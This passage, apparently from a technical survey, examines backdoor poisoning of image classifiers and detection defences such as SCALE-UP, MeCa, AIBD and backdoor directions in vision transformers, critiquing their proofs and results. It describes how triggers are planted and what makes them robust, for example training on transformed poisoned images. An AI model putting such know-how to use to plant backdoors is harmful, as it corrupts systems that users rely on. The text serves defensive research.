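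$$\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} Q(x'+\delta,\, x'_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N_b} Q(x'+\delta,\, x_i).$$

They then let $N_p$ approach $N_b$, so that each clean image has a poisoned counterpart. The two differ only in the trigger's pixels, where the triggered input matches the poisoned one. The proof ends with the inequality

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}\Big(1 - e^{-2\gamma\|m \odot (t - x_i)\|^2}\Big) > 0,$$

which holds whenever the trigger changes the images at all. Pu and colleagues conclude that the model assigns $x'+\delta$ to the target class.

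The original theorem uses the brightened image $n \cdot x'$ in place of $x'+\delta$. In that version, the poisoned image is the closer match if the sum of

$$(t-x_i)^2 + 2(n-1)(t-x_i)\,t$$

over the trigger's pixels is positive. Guo and colleagues assume that the second term averages out to about zero. For a white trigger ($t = 1$) it is never negative, so the argument is safe. But for a dark grey trigger pixel of 0.3 on a bright image pixel of 0.8, the expression is $0.25 - 0.3(n-1)$, which is already negative at $n = 2$. The proof also leaves out the cap on pixel values, which causes many of the failures in practice.

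### The argument at realistic poisoning rates

Two steps in the extended proof are flawed. First, the last inequality omits the perturbation $\delta$, so the conclusion would cover every perturbation, including one that removes the trigger and restores the clean image. Dropping $\delta$ is valid only if the perturbation leaves the trigger largely intact. Second, the proof takes the limit $N_p \to N_b$, which means that half the training set is poisoned. Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attack is most effective near that point, but they poisoned only 5–10% of the data in their main experiments.

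A short calculation, which neither paper makes, shows how much these steps matter. Let $d = \|m \odot (t - x_i)\|$ be the size of the trigger, treated as the same for every image. Let $r = N_p/N_b$ be the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, and $s$ the share of the trigger that the perturbation erases. The calculation also assumes that the backgrounds of the poisoned samples are typical of the clean images.

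Outside the trigger's pixels, the perturbed input is equally far from a clean image and from its poisoned version, so that part of the distance cancels. Inside them, if the perturbation fades the trigger by a share $s$, the squared distance to the poisoned version is $s^2d^2$ and the squared distance to the clean image is $(1-s)^2d^2$. The difference is $(1-2s)d^2$. A poisoned sample therefore counts $e^{2\gamma d^2(1-2s)}$ times as much as a clean image with the same background, but there are only $r$ poisoned samples for each clean one. The poisoned samples outweigh the clean ones when $r\,e^{2\gamma d^2(1-2s)} \ge 1$, or

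$$2\gamma d^2(1-2s) \;\ge\; \ln(1/r).$$

The table gives the largest share of the trigger that a perturbation can erase before the guarantee fails, for two trigger strengths.

| Poisoned per clean sample ($r$) | $\ln(1/r)$ | $2\gamma d^2 = 6$ | $2\gamma d^2 = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 31% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | no guarantee | 21% |

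With as many poisoned as clean samples, the guarantee holds even if a perturbation erases up to half of the trigger. At $r = 0.05$, the ratio that Pu and colleagues use in most experiments, the guarantee holds for the weaker trigger only if it loses no more than a quarter. At $r = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 6.9, which is more than 6, so the guarantee fails even for an unperturbed image.

The formula also covers random noise if $s$ is the component of the perturbation that points from the trigger towards the clean pixels, divided by $d$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value gives $s$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma/d$. A white 3×3 square on mid-grey has 27 colour values that each differ from the background by 0.5, so $d \approx 2.6$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ then typically erases or adds only about 4% of the trigger, which agrees with the robustness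 of BadNets in the noise experiment.

The calculation does not apply to WaNet or ISSBA. Like the published proofs, it requires the trigger and the image content to occupy separate pixels. A patch trigger meets this requirement, but Blend, SIG, WaNet and ISSBA change pixels that still carry content.

The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary. With ten classes, the target class only has to score higher than each of the others and doesn't need half of the total. Real attacks also work where the condition isn't met. In the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, which used one poisoned sample for about 12,000 clean ones, the condition would require $2\gamma d^2$ to be at least 9.4 even without a perturbation. When Guo and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of BadNets to 0.4%, the attack success rate was under 70%. SCALE-UP still had an AUC above 0.95 for triggered images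 on which the attack succeeded and above 0.8 for all triggered images, though the higher figure excludes the images on which the trigger was weakest.

Some triggered inputs are robust at low poisoning rates, but the theorem doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a trained network learns which features predict the label and can give a small trigger far more weight than its share of the pixels. The kernel $Q$ can't do this because it compares raw pixels and has no learned features. Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that the network must overfit the poisoned samples, and they expect detection to degrade sharply when the attack success rate is low.

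Like the analogy with adversarial training, the theorem also leaves open how fragile clean images are. The evidence for that is experimental.

### How MeCa widens a partial gap

Pu and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 after poisoning 5% of the training data with BadNets or Blend. They replaced a randomly placed patch of each training image with a perturbation $\delta$, rather than adding random noise, and compared the predictions before and after using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(x)$. They computed $\delta$ from a single gradient of the loss, whereas PGD takes many steps, then scaled it to length 1 and capped each value at $\pm\varepsilon$.

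This perturbation, which Pu and colleagues call adversarial, is closer to covering up part of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the entries of a vector of length 1 are typically only about 0.018 in size, which makes the patch almost uniform. A random patch can miss a small trigger in the corner entirely, which is the most favourable case for the kernel argument.

In the histograms of $D(x)$ for both attacks, most poisoned samples had a low divergence, but so did some clean ones. Even a modest overlap would rule out a simple threshold. In a training set of 50,000 images with 2,500 poisoned samples, if 10% of the clean images fell in the same range as the poisoned ones, the defender would flag 4,750 clean images, almost two for each poisoned sample.

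Their defence, MeCa, therefore uses only the other end of the scale, where a high divergence suggests that a sample is clean. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. Rank the samples by divergence and set aside the most easily disturbed ones as probably clean.
3. Unlearn these samples, by changing the weights to raise the loss on them.
4. Train on the remaining samples, which now contain a higher share of poison, and repeat with a larger group set aside each time.
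5. Treat every sample that the resulting network misclassifies as clean, and train a new network on those samples.

By design, the loop raises the network's attack success rate and lowers its accuracy on the real task over successive rounds, so clean and poisoned samples become easier to separate. The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know the poisoning rate.

Pu and colleagues tested MeCa on four datasets against BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet and PhysicalBA, a patch attack meant for physical objects. They also tested it against three adaptive attacks, TaCT, AdaptiveBlend and AdaptivePatch, which add cover samples to make poisoned data harder to detect. TaCT's trigger is meant to work on only one source class. The table gives average accuracy, then average attack success rate, in per cent. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of a large photograph collection, and CIFAR-100 is similar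 to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Five attacks, no defence | Five attacks, MeCa | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, MeCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 94.1 / 84.3 | 70.2 / 0.0 | 94.6 / 62.8 | 70.0 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 / 88.4 | 85.1 / 0.5 | 83.6 / 51.3 | 82.9 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6 / 88.4 | 59.0 / 0.2 | 47.9 / 55.5 | 61.6 / 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.8 / 98.8 | 37.9 / 0.0 | 36.8 / 37.1 | 39.8 / 0.0 |

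MeCa kept the success rate of every attack at or below 2.64%, the rate for SIG on CIFAR-10. Pu and colleagues compared it with seven other defences, and none matched both its accuracy and its low attack success rates across the datasets. One of the seven, which treats samples as poisoned if their features are highly sensitive to transformations such as rotation, left an average attack success rate of 41% on CIFAR-10. Pu and colleagues kept each defence's settings fixed across attacks and acknowledge that other papers report different results with other settings.

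MeCa lowers accuracy more than most of the averages suggest. On Imagenette, accuracy fell by 24 points, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 72.1% to 60.5% for BadNets and from 71.1% to 58.2% for PhysicalBA. The CIFAR-100 average fell by less than two points only because the undefended models for the other three attacks were just 52–54% accurate, and MeCa's models were more accurate than those. With no poison in the training data, MeCa lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 86.0%.

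Pu and colleagues may have tested the defended models only on images from outside the target class, which would explain a pattern in their results. On CIFAR-10, the figures without a defence are whole tenths of a per cent, as a test on 1,000 images would give, but nearly all the figures after a defence, for both accuracy and attack success, are multiples of 1/910. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding fraction is 1/988. If the target class was left out, a defence could discard much of that class without any visible loss of accuracy, and the attack success rate would fall to zero partly because the network rarely predicted that class.

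The results on CIFAR-10 held for two other architectures. Average accuracy over all eight attacks was 88.7% with ResNet-34 and 81.9% with MobileNetV2, compared with 88.6% and 84.3% without an attack, and the attack success rate was 0% throughout. MeCa also worked when Pu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10%, 15% and 20%. They did not test rates below 5%, where the kernel argument is weakest. Relabelling the suspected poisoned samples with the new network's predictions and adding them to the training data raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.3% to 86.7%.

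The adaptive attacks are a weaker test than their name suggests, because they were designed to blur the difference between poisoned and clean samples in general, not to counter MeCa's perturbation. Some were also weak even without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, undefended TaCT succeeded on only 13.7% of triggered images, already below the 20% threshold that Pu and colleagues use to count a defence as successful.

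MeCa's success is only indirect evidence of a robustness gap. At a poisoning rate of 5%, even a random selection of samples would be about 95% clean, so the loop might work with a very weak gap or none. A version that set aside random samples would show how much the divergence ranking contributes, but Pu and colleagues did not include one in their ablation tests. The histograms are more direct evidence, but they cover only two attacks on one dataset.

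### Scaling weights and switching off neurons

Hou and colleagues scale a network's weights instead of an image's pixels, because weights have no maximum value. Their detector, IBD-PSC, amplifies batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside a network, by multiplying their learned parameters by 1.5. It starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean set. It then makes five such networks, each with one more amplified layer than the one before, and flags an image if their average confidence in the class predicted by the unmodified network is above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC's AUC was 0.998 for the Blend attack and 0.984 for WaNet, compared with 0.644 and 0.672 for SCALE-UP in the same tests. Its AUC stayed above 0.98 for three attacks at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. To explain these results, Hou and colleagues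 prove, under assumptions about how features are distributed, that amplifying a layer enough pushes every input into the target class. Triggered images are already classified as the target, so their predicted class doesn't change.

Li and colleagues disturb the network with dropout instead. Their detector, PSBD, compares the network's confidence in its original prediction with the average confidence over three runs with dropout, and flags the training samples whose confidence falls least. The defender chooses a dropout rate that changes about 80% of predictions for a small clean set. At such a rate, predictions for BadNets and WaNet samples on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Across seven attacks, PSBD flagged on average 99.4% of poisoned and 13.6% of clean samples on CIFAR-10, 95.5% and 19.2% on traffic signs, and 92.9% and 12.1% on Tiny ImageNet. When Li and colleagues instead measured how much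 confidence varied between dropout runs, WaNet samples were sometimes at least as unstable as clean ones.

Results from both methods suggest that triggered images may also look robust because the network defaults to the target class. On CIFAR-10, almost all the clean images whose class changed under dropout moved to the target class. A network without a backdoor also had a preferred class, which received about 60% of the changed predictions, so poisoning may simply make the target class the default. Li and colleagues compared the internal features of a clean image and its triggered version in a BadNets network, and found them almost identical under dropout. They take this as support for their view that training biases neurons towards the target class. But if the features are the same, the network would predict the target class for either image, so detecting the trigger can't explain why the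 triggered image keeps its prediction.

If this is the whole explanation, clean images from the target class should look as robust as triggered ones. For SCALE-UP they often do, since Hou and colleagues found that across eight attacks it wrongly flagged 54–94% of clean target-class images, compared with 19–29% of clean images from other classes. Guo and colleagues had noticed that some classes are more stable than others, and one version of their detector adjusts the score for the predicted class.

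The results for IBD-PSC differ for most attacks. It flagged fewer than 5% of clean target-class images for five of the eight attacks, including 0.2% for BadNets, but 69% for WaNet. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the theorem of Hou and colleagues, because if amplification moves all predictions to the target class, clean target-class images should also keep their predicted class. Hou and colleagues call the behaviour of these images unexpected. On Tiny ImageNet, most clean images moved to a class other than the target under dropout, and PSBD still worked. The trigger itself therefore seems to add some stability in many attacks, but a comparison with clean images from all classes will overstate this effect.

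## How many adversarial steps it takes to flip a triggered image

Unlike brightening, random noise and dropout, PGD moves an image toward the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues used it on backdoored networks and found that poisoned samples take more steps to flip than clean ones. Pu and colleagues' MeCa histograms suggested a similar gap, but with a much cruder perturbation.

### Counting steps under six backdoors

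Yin and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training data for each with a different attack. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, SIG, Trojan, WaNet and Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image. They counted how many PGD steps it took to flip the training samples. In their defence experiments, each step changed a pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

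For all six attacks, poisoned samples tended to need more steps than clean ones, but the distributions overlapped because some poisoned samples flipped after only a few steps. The average count also differed between attacks, so a threshold that suits one would fail for another. The histogram for WaNet runs past 20 steps. At 1/255 per step, 20 steps can change a pixel by up to 8% of its range.

The paper doesn't state PGD's size limit, which affects how to interpret the high step counts. With a limit of 8/255, a common choice, a pixel could reach the limit after eight steps. Later steps would only rearrange the perturbation within that limit, so a count of 20 would not mean the boundary was two and a half times as far away as for a count of 8.

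Poisoned samples took more adversarial steps to flip for Dynamic, Trojan and WaNet than for BadNets and Blend, and Yin and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks need more steps. Success rates don't support that ranking, since Blend, WaNet and Trojan all succeeded on 100% of triggered images. STRIP detected WaNet images poorly, so a warp trigger can evidently withstand many small, targeted pixel changes and still stop working when another image is overlaid.

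For every attack, at least 40% of the poisoned samples that flipped went to their true class. An even spread over the nine non-target classes would have put about 11% there. Yin and colleagues suggest that PGD had stopped the backdoor neurons from responding, so the network classified the images by their content, but they did not examine individual neurons.

The SIG result makes sense only if some of the images came from other classes and had false labels, which the paper doesn't explain. In Barni and colleagues' clean-label version of SIG, every poisoned sample already belongs to the target class, so it can't flip from the target class to its true class.

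### Turning step counts into a defence

The defence built on these findings, AIBD (adversarial-inspired backdoor defence), doesn't need to know the trigger or the poisoning rate. It first trains a network on all the data, poison included, and runs PGD on every sample to get its step count $k_i$ and the class it flips to. It then adjusts each count by the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

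$$k_i \leftarrow \big(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(\nabla_{x_i} L)\big)\, k_i.$$

The gradient has one component per pixel value, so the formula presumably uses its length. The multiplier is then one half when the gradient is zero and falls towards zero as the gradient grows. It is about 0.27 for a clean sample with a gradient of length 1 and about 0.5 for a poisoned sample with almost no gradient, so the clean sample would need nearly twice as many steps to get the same score.

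Next, the defender has to decide how many samples to treat as poisoned. AIBD starts with the 20% with the highest scores, replaces their labels with the classes they flipped to, and retrains for a few epochs. If accuracy drops well below the original network's, it tries 18%, then 16%, and so on down to 2%, stopping at the first share that keeps accuracy close to the original.

Selecting too many samples lowers accuracy because some of them are clean, and when PGD flips a correctly classified clean image, the new class must be wrong. If the true poisoning rate is 10% and AIBD selects 20%, at least 5,000 of the 50,000 training images get false labels. This explanation is simpler than the one Yin and colleagues give, which is catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it had learned about clean images. Selecting too few samples leaves some of the poison in the training set. The defender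 can't observe the attack success rate, so AIBD selects the largest share that doesn't harm accuracy.

Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, AIBD caught 98.4% of poisoned samples and wrongly selected 1.4% of clean ones. BadNets was the hardest to detect, at 96.7%. The comparison leaves out WaNet. At these rates, AIBD would have selected about 11% of the training set, although the published procedure allows only 10% or 12%.

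SCALE-UP did no better than chance in the same comparison, selecting about 32% of both the poisoned and the clean samples. It had done far better on CIFAR-10 in tests by Li and colleagues, so AIBD's lead may reflect a poor configuration of SCALE-UP.

Yin and colleagues also compared the networks each defence produced. Besides Anti-Backdoor Learning, they tested neural attention distillation (NAD), which repairs a network using clean data, and two training methods, decoupling-based defence (DBD) and causality-inspired defence (CBD). The table gives accuracy, then attack success rate, both as percentages averaged over the six attacks. For traffic signs, they used a different architecture, WideResNet.

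| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 / 99.7 | 95.8 / 99.6 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.0 / 8.1 | 89.5 / 4.7 |
| NAD | 83.1 / 3.5 | 85.3 / 0.5 |
| DBD | 81.0 / 18.5 | 94.9 / 3.4 |
| CBD | 82.8 / 32.8 | 95.3 / 1.8 |
| AIBD | 85.0 / 0.3 | 95.7 / 0.1 |

The paper reports CBD's average success rate on CIFAR-10 as 64.53%, but the six results behind it average 32.8%. AIBD performs better than CBD with either figure. When the data contained no poison, AIBD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 88.3% to 87.3%.

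Relabelling samples with the class they flipped to contributes less than you might expect from the 40% figure. When Yin and colleagues gave the selected samples random labels instead, average accuracy was 83.2% and the attack success rate was 1.3%, compared with 85.0% and 0.3% when they used the flipped-to class. So most of the protection comes from finding the poisoned samples and breaking their link to the target class.

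The defence was weaker when only 1% of the data was poisoned. AIBD's smallest selection, 2% of the data, is twice the size of that poisoned set, so it would have included every poisoned sample if they had all ranked at the top. Some poisoned samples must therefore have scored no higher than many clean ones, which suggests that the gap is smaller at low poisoning rates.

### Would equally confident clean images need as many steps?

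Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily the network classifies poisoned samples. The trigger is strongly tied to the target class, so the loss on a poisoned sample is low and its gradient is small. They argue that PGD needs more steps as a result, because it works by adding up gradients. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient moves a pixel just as far as a large one, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

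A better explanation starts from the margin $m$, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction flips when $m$ reaches zero. If the margin's slope stays constant along the way, a step of size $\alpha$ lowers it by $\alpha\|\nabla_x m\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the components. The number of steps is then roughly

$$k \approx \frac{m}{\alpha\,\|\nabla_x m\|_1}.$$

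A poisoned sample could need more steps because its margin is large or because its margin falls slowly. A larger margin means higher confidence. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 6 gives 99.75% and a margin of 12 gives 99.9994%. If both margins fall at the same rate, the sample with a margin of 12 takes twice as many steps to flip, even though both probabilities are close to 100%.

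The size of the loss gradient can't separate these two causes. In the two-class case $\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\nabla_x m$, so for any given margin slope, the gradient shrinks as confidence rises. This also affects AIBD's detection results, because its score multiplies the step count by a term that depends on the loss gradient and so already favors confident predictions. The main paper gives no results without that term.

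Comparing poisoned and clean samples with the same margin or loss, and counting the steps needed to flip each, would show whether triggered images are robust beyond their confidence. Yin and colleagues did not make this comparison. If the gap in steps disappeared among matched samples, the trigger would still have caused the original gap by raising the target class's score, but a defender could get much the same information from the loss without running PGD. If the gap remained, the network's output would also have to be flatter near triggered images.

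One comparison suggests that loss explains much of the gap. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which selects samples by their early loss, caught 90.9% of the poisoned samples and wrongly selected 1.1% of the clean ones, not far behind AIBD. However, it measures loss at a different time, so the comparison isn't matched. The return to the true class is harder to explain by confidence alone, because a high margin doesn't determine which class comes second. It suggests that the network still represents the image's content despite the trigger.

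### The backdoor as a direction in a vision transformer

Examining a network's internal features shows more directly what PGD changes. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench rather than ResNets. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches. Each layer adds its output to the tokens' running state, and the network makes its prediction from the class token's final state.

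Their method requires the trigger. They take a set $P$ of pairs, each consisting of a clean image $x$ and its triggered version $x'$, run both through the network, and average the difference in their internal states $h^l$ at layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\big(h^l(x') - h^l(x)\big).$$

The result, $r^l$, is the backdoor direction at that layer. One version uses the class token, and another uses all the tokens joined together.

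A difference in averages could be a by-product of the trigger that doesn't affect predictions, so Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the direction $r^l$ does affect them. In the first test, called steering, they added $r^l$ to the network's internal state at one layer for clean images and subtracted it for triggered images. Across 33 networks in which the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, adding the all-token direction sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images. With the class token alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%.

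The second test changes the weights permanently. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the running state, including the one that first turns patches into tokens, they compute

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W,$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. This is weight orthogonalization. It removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along $\hat r$, so these matrices can no longer write the backdoor signal in that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (82.8% before and 82.0% after). The exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, where one network still assigned 53.9% of triggered images to the target class.

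On a dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy can hide a side effect, because losing one class entirely lowers accuracy by only about one point. The appendix lists recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises, for what must be a single class, presumably the target. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, recall fell from 90% to 0% for Trojan and from 75% to 14% for WaNet. The Trojan attack may have failed because the network no longer predicted the target class. The evidence is clearer on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poison, where each attack's success rate fell below 1% while recall after the change was 88% for Trojan, 90% for ISSBA and 70% for WaNet.

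The direction also shows where the network processes different triggers. Steering the class token starts to work at earlier layers for faint triggers spread over the image, such as WaNet and ISSBA, than for visible patch triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a faint, spread-out trigger in each image patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires different detectors at different positions. A smaller test with BadNets and WaNet on two other kinds of vision transformer gave a similar result.

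### PGD reverses the backdoor direction

Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 on test images and measured how the class token's state changed. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poison, 22% of triggered images returned to their original class for Blend, 26% for WaNet and 48% for Trojan. An even spread over the 99 possible classes would put about 1% in the original class.

To see whether PGD undid the backdoor internally, they computed the cosine similarity between the change in the class token and $r^l$. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the last layer listed, images that returned to their original class averaged between −0.82 and −0.93 for six attacks, and −0.66 for Trojan. PGD therefore moved the internal state almost directly backwards along the backdoor direction. It did so for BadNets too. A change of 8/255 per pixel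 can't erase that attack's bright patch, so PGD must have suppressed the network's response to it.

Some reversal in the last layers is unavoidable. The backdoor direction there includes whatever raises the target class's score, and any change that flips the prediction has to lower that score. The earlier layers are therefore more informative. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the average for WaNet was already −0.73 at layer 6. For BadNets it was only −0.13 at layer 6 and reached −0.85 at layer 10. This matches the steering results, in which patch triggers reach the class token later.

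For most attacks, images that flipped to some other class showed nearly as strong a reversal as those that returned to their original class. Flipping a triggered image to any class thus seems to involve removing the backdoor signal, and something else determines the new class.

Karayalçin and colleagues use this to explain the step gap, arguing that PGD needs its extra steps to reverse the backdoor. The mechanism is plausible, but they didn't test whether images with a stronger backdoor signal take longer to flip. They also didn't measure the gap themselves, so their work isn't an independent replication. They gave clean images 5 steps and triggered images 15, relying on Yin and colleagues' finding that triggered images need more.

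Their Trojan results may still contain evidence of a gap. The main paper reports that 47.6% of triggered images returned to their original class, while the appendix counts 156 out of 3,200, or 4.9%. The two figures agree if the 47.6% covers only the images that PGD flipped, about 330. Figures for the other attacks fit this reading, and imply that PGD flipped nearly all triggered images for Blend and WaNet. If this reading is correct, about 90% of triggered Trojan images kept the target class after 15 steps. The same arithmetic implies that 5 steps were enough to flip more than 90% of clean images in that network, though this may include images that it misclassified from the start. That would be a very large gap, but it rests on an inference about how the authors calculated their percentages.

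### Attacks on clean images drift to the target class

If PGD removes the backdoor signal from triggered images, it might also add the signal to clean ones. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that it often does. They ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts as a success, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a network without a backdoor, the resulting adversarial examples were spread evenly over the classes. In networks with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% were classified as the target class, regardless of which class was the target.

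Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* and reported the same drift for other ways of generating adversarial examples and of limiting their size. They also compared features taken just before the network's final layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an adversarial example and the triggered version of the same image was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the attack. When the adversarial example was made for a clean network, the distance was 1.60 to 2.64. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two images that a network assigns to the same class are likely to have similar features at that depth anyway.

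Both papers suggest that PGD finds the backdoor neurons because activating them is an easy way to change the prediction. They support this with a theorem for a linear classifier. Let $P$ be a trigger that the attacker adds to $\ell$ training images, $K$ the number of classes, and $\tau$ the margin by which the classifier separates the clean data. If $r$ is the adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ its component along the trigger, then under further assumptions

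$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4 + \big(\ell|P|^2 + \sqrt2K/(e^\tau+K)\big)^2}}.$$

The bound doesn't guarantee Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. As $\ell|P|^2$ grows, the right-hand side approaches but never exceeds 0.38, so the perturbation could still be 67 degrees away from the trigger. But a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a component of about 0.02 along the trigger, so even 0.38 would be far above chance.

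The defence that Mu and colleagues built on the idea provides better support for it. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labelled adversarial examples, then on clean images. If adversarial examples contain the backdoor signal, this should teach the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the WaNet attack fell from 99.5% to 0.46%, compared with 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

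Most of this evidence comes from datasets with few classes. Mu and colleagues show the drift on CIFAR-10 and on 15 of the 43 classes of traffic signs, and they chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor. The ImageNet experiments by Niu and colleagues use only 10 of its 1,000 classes. The vision-transformer results cover more classes. For 10% poison, the table gives the percentage of 3,200 adversarial examples made from clean images that were classified as the target class, calculated from the counts in the appendix of Karayalçin and colleagues. The BPP attack's trigger is a subtle reduction in the number of colours.

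| Attack | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6 | 7.6 | – |
| Blend | 19.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Trojan | 17.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 37.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ISSBA | 15.9 | 0.1 | 69.5 |
| BPP | 20.5 | 41.5 | – |
| Even spread over wrong classes | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the drift appears for every attack, though it is weaker than the 40% that Mu and colleagues found with ResNet. On CIFAR-100, it disappears for Blend, Trojan and ISSBA. For BadNets and WaNet, the target class still receives several times an even share, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes receive similar numbers, so a defender couldn't identify the target this way. The BPP and ISSBA results show that more classes don't always weaken the drift, but the ISSBA result on Tiny ImageNet is erratic because the share was only about 4% at poisoning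 rates of 1% and 5%.

An adversarial example that reaches the target class doesn't necessarily use the backdoor. For WaNet on CIFAR-100, examples that reached the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the backdoor direction at layer 6, compared with −0.13 for the rest. For BadNets, the two groups were indistinguishable at that layer (0.05 and 0.06) and separated clearly only near the output. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to PGD's limit on perturbation size, which lets it imitate a faint trigger but not a visible patch.

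The drift may also contribute to the step gap. If a backdoor gives PGD a short route from clean images to the target class, those images could be easier to flip than they would be in an unpoisoned network, which would explain part of the gap. Measuring this effect would require counting the steps for the same clean images in networks with and without a backdoor. The main paper by Yin and colleagues does not include this comparison.

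## The view that triggered inputs are more fragile than clean ones

Poisoned samples usually show many different objects, but in most attacks the trigger looks the same in all of them. A network trains on cars at many angles, sizes and positions, so it has to learn features that survive such changes. It trains on a patch trigger in only one corner and at one size, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise the patch anywhere else. On this view, the network overfits to the exact pattern, and a change that leaves a car recognisable can stop the trigger from working.

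### Moving, dimming and flipping a trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested this view with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3×3 black and grey square in one corner, which they altered only in the test images. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, while brightening them made no difference.

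Li and colleagues also transformed whole test images. The table shows their ResNet-34 results in per cent, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Test images | BadNets | Blend | Label-Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 98.7 |
| Flipped left to right | 93.6 / 0.8 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 92.3 / 98.8 |
| Shrunk and padded | 91.4 / 1.5 | 90.6 / 1.8 | 89.9 / 4.8 |

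Flipping the image stopped BadNets almost completely and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. This is probably the clearest evidence for the second view, because it compares predictions for triggered and clean images under the same change. The Label-Consistent attack still worked after the flip, perhaps because its usual trigger has a pattern in all four corners, so a flipped image still has one in each.

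The fragility is avoidable, however. When Li and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images before training on them, the trigger became much more robust to transformations. The network had then seen the trigger in many positions, as it had seen cars.

### Feature consistency under transformations

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, measured the change in a network's features instead of its predictions. Their metric, feature consistency towards transformations (FCT), is

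$$\Delta(x) = \|f(x) - f(\tau(x))\|_2^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a transformation such as a rotation and $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for image $x$ before its final classifier. Despite the name, a high value means low consistency.

In a backdoored network, poisoned samples cluster together in feature space whatever objects they show. Rotating the images broke up this cluster and moved the samples close to clean images of their true classes. Clean samples moved much less. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the network overfits to the trigger, since the features apparently did not reflect the object until rotation disrupted the trigger pattern.

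To find poisoned samples in a training set, they train a network on all the data for two epochs and compute $\Delta$ for every sample. They treat the 20% with the lowest values as clean, the 5% with the highest as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain. They leave out the usual random crops and flips because these would make it harder for the network to learn the backdoor. Leaving them out probably also keeps the trigger fragile, given what Li and colleagues found about training on transformed images.

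Two defences use the split:

- D-ST trains a new network. It first learns features by contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image. It uses labels at this stage only for the samples it treats as clean. It then trains the classifier on those samples while raising the loss on the suspected poison.
- D-BR repairs a backdoored network. It alternates between one epoch of unlearning the suspected poison and one epoch of ordinary training on the clean group.

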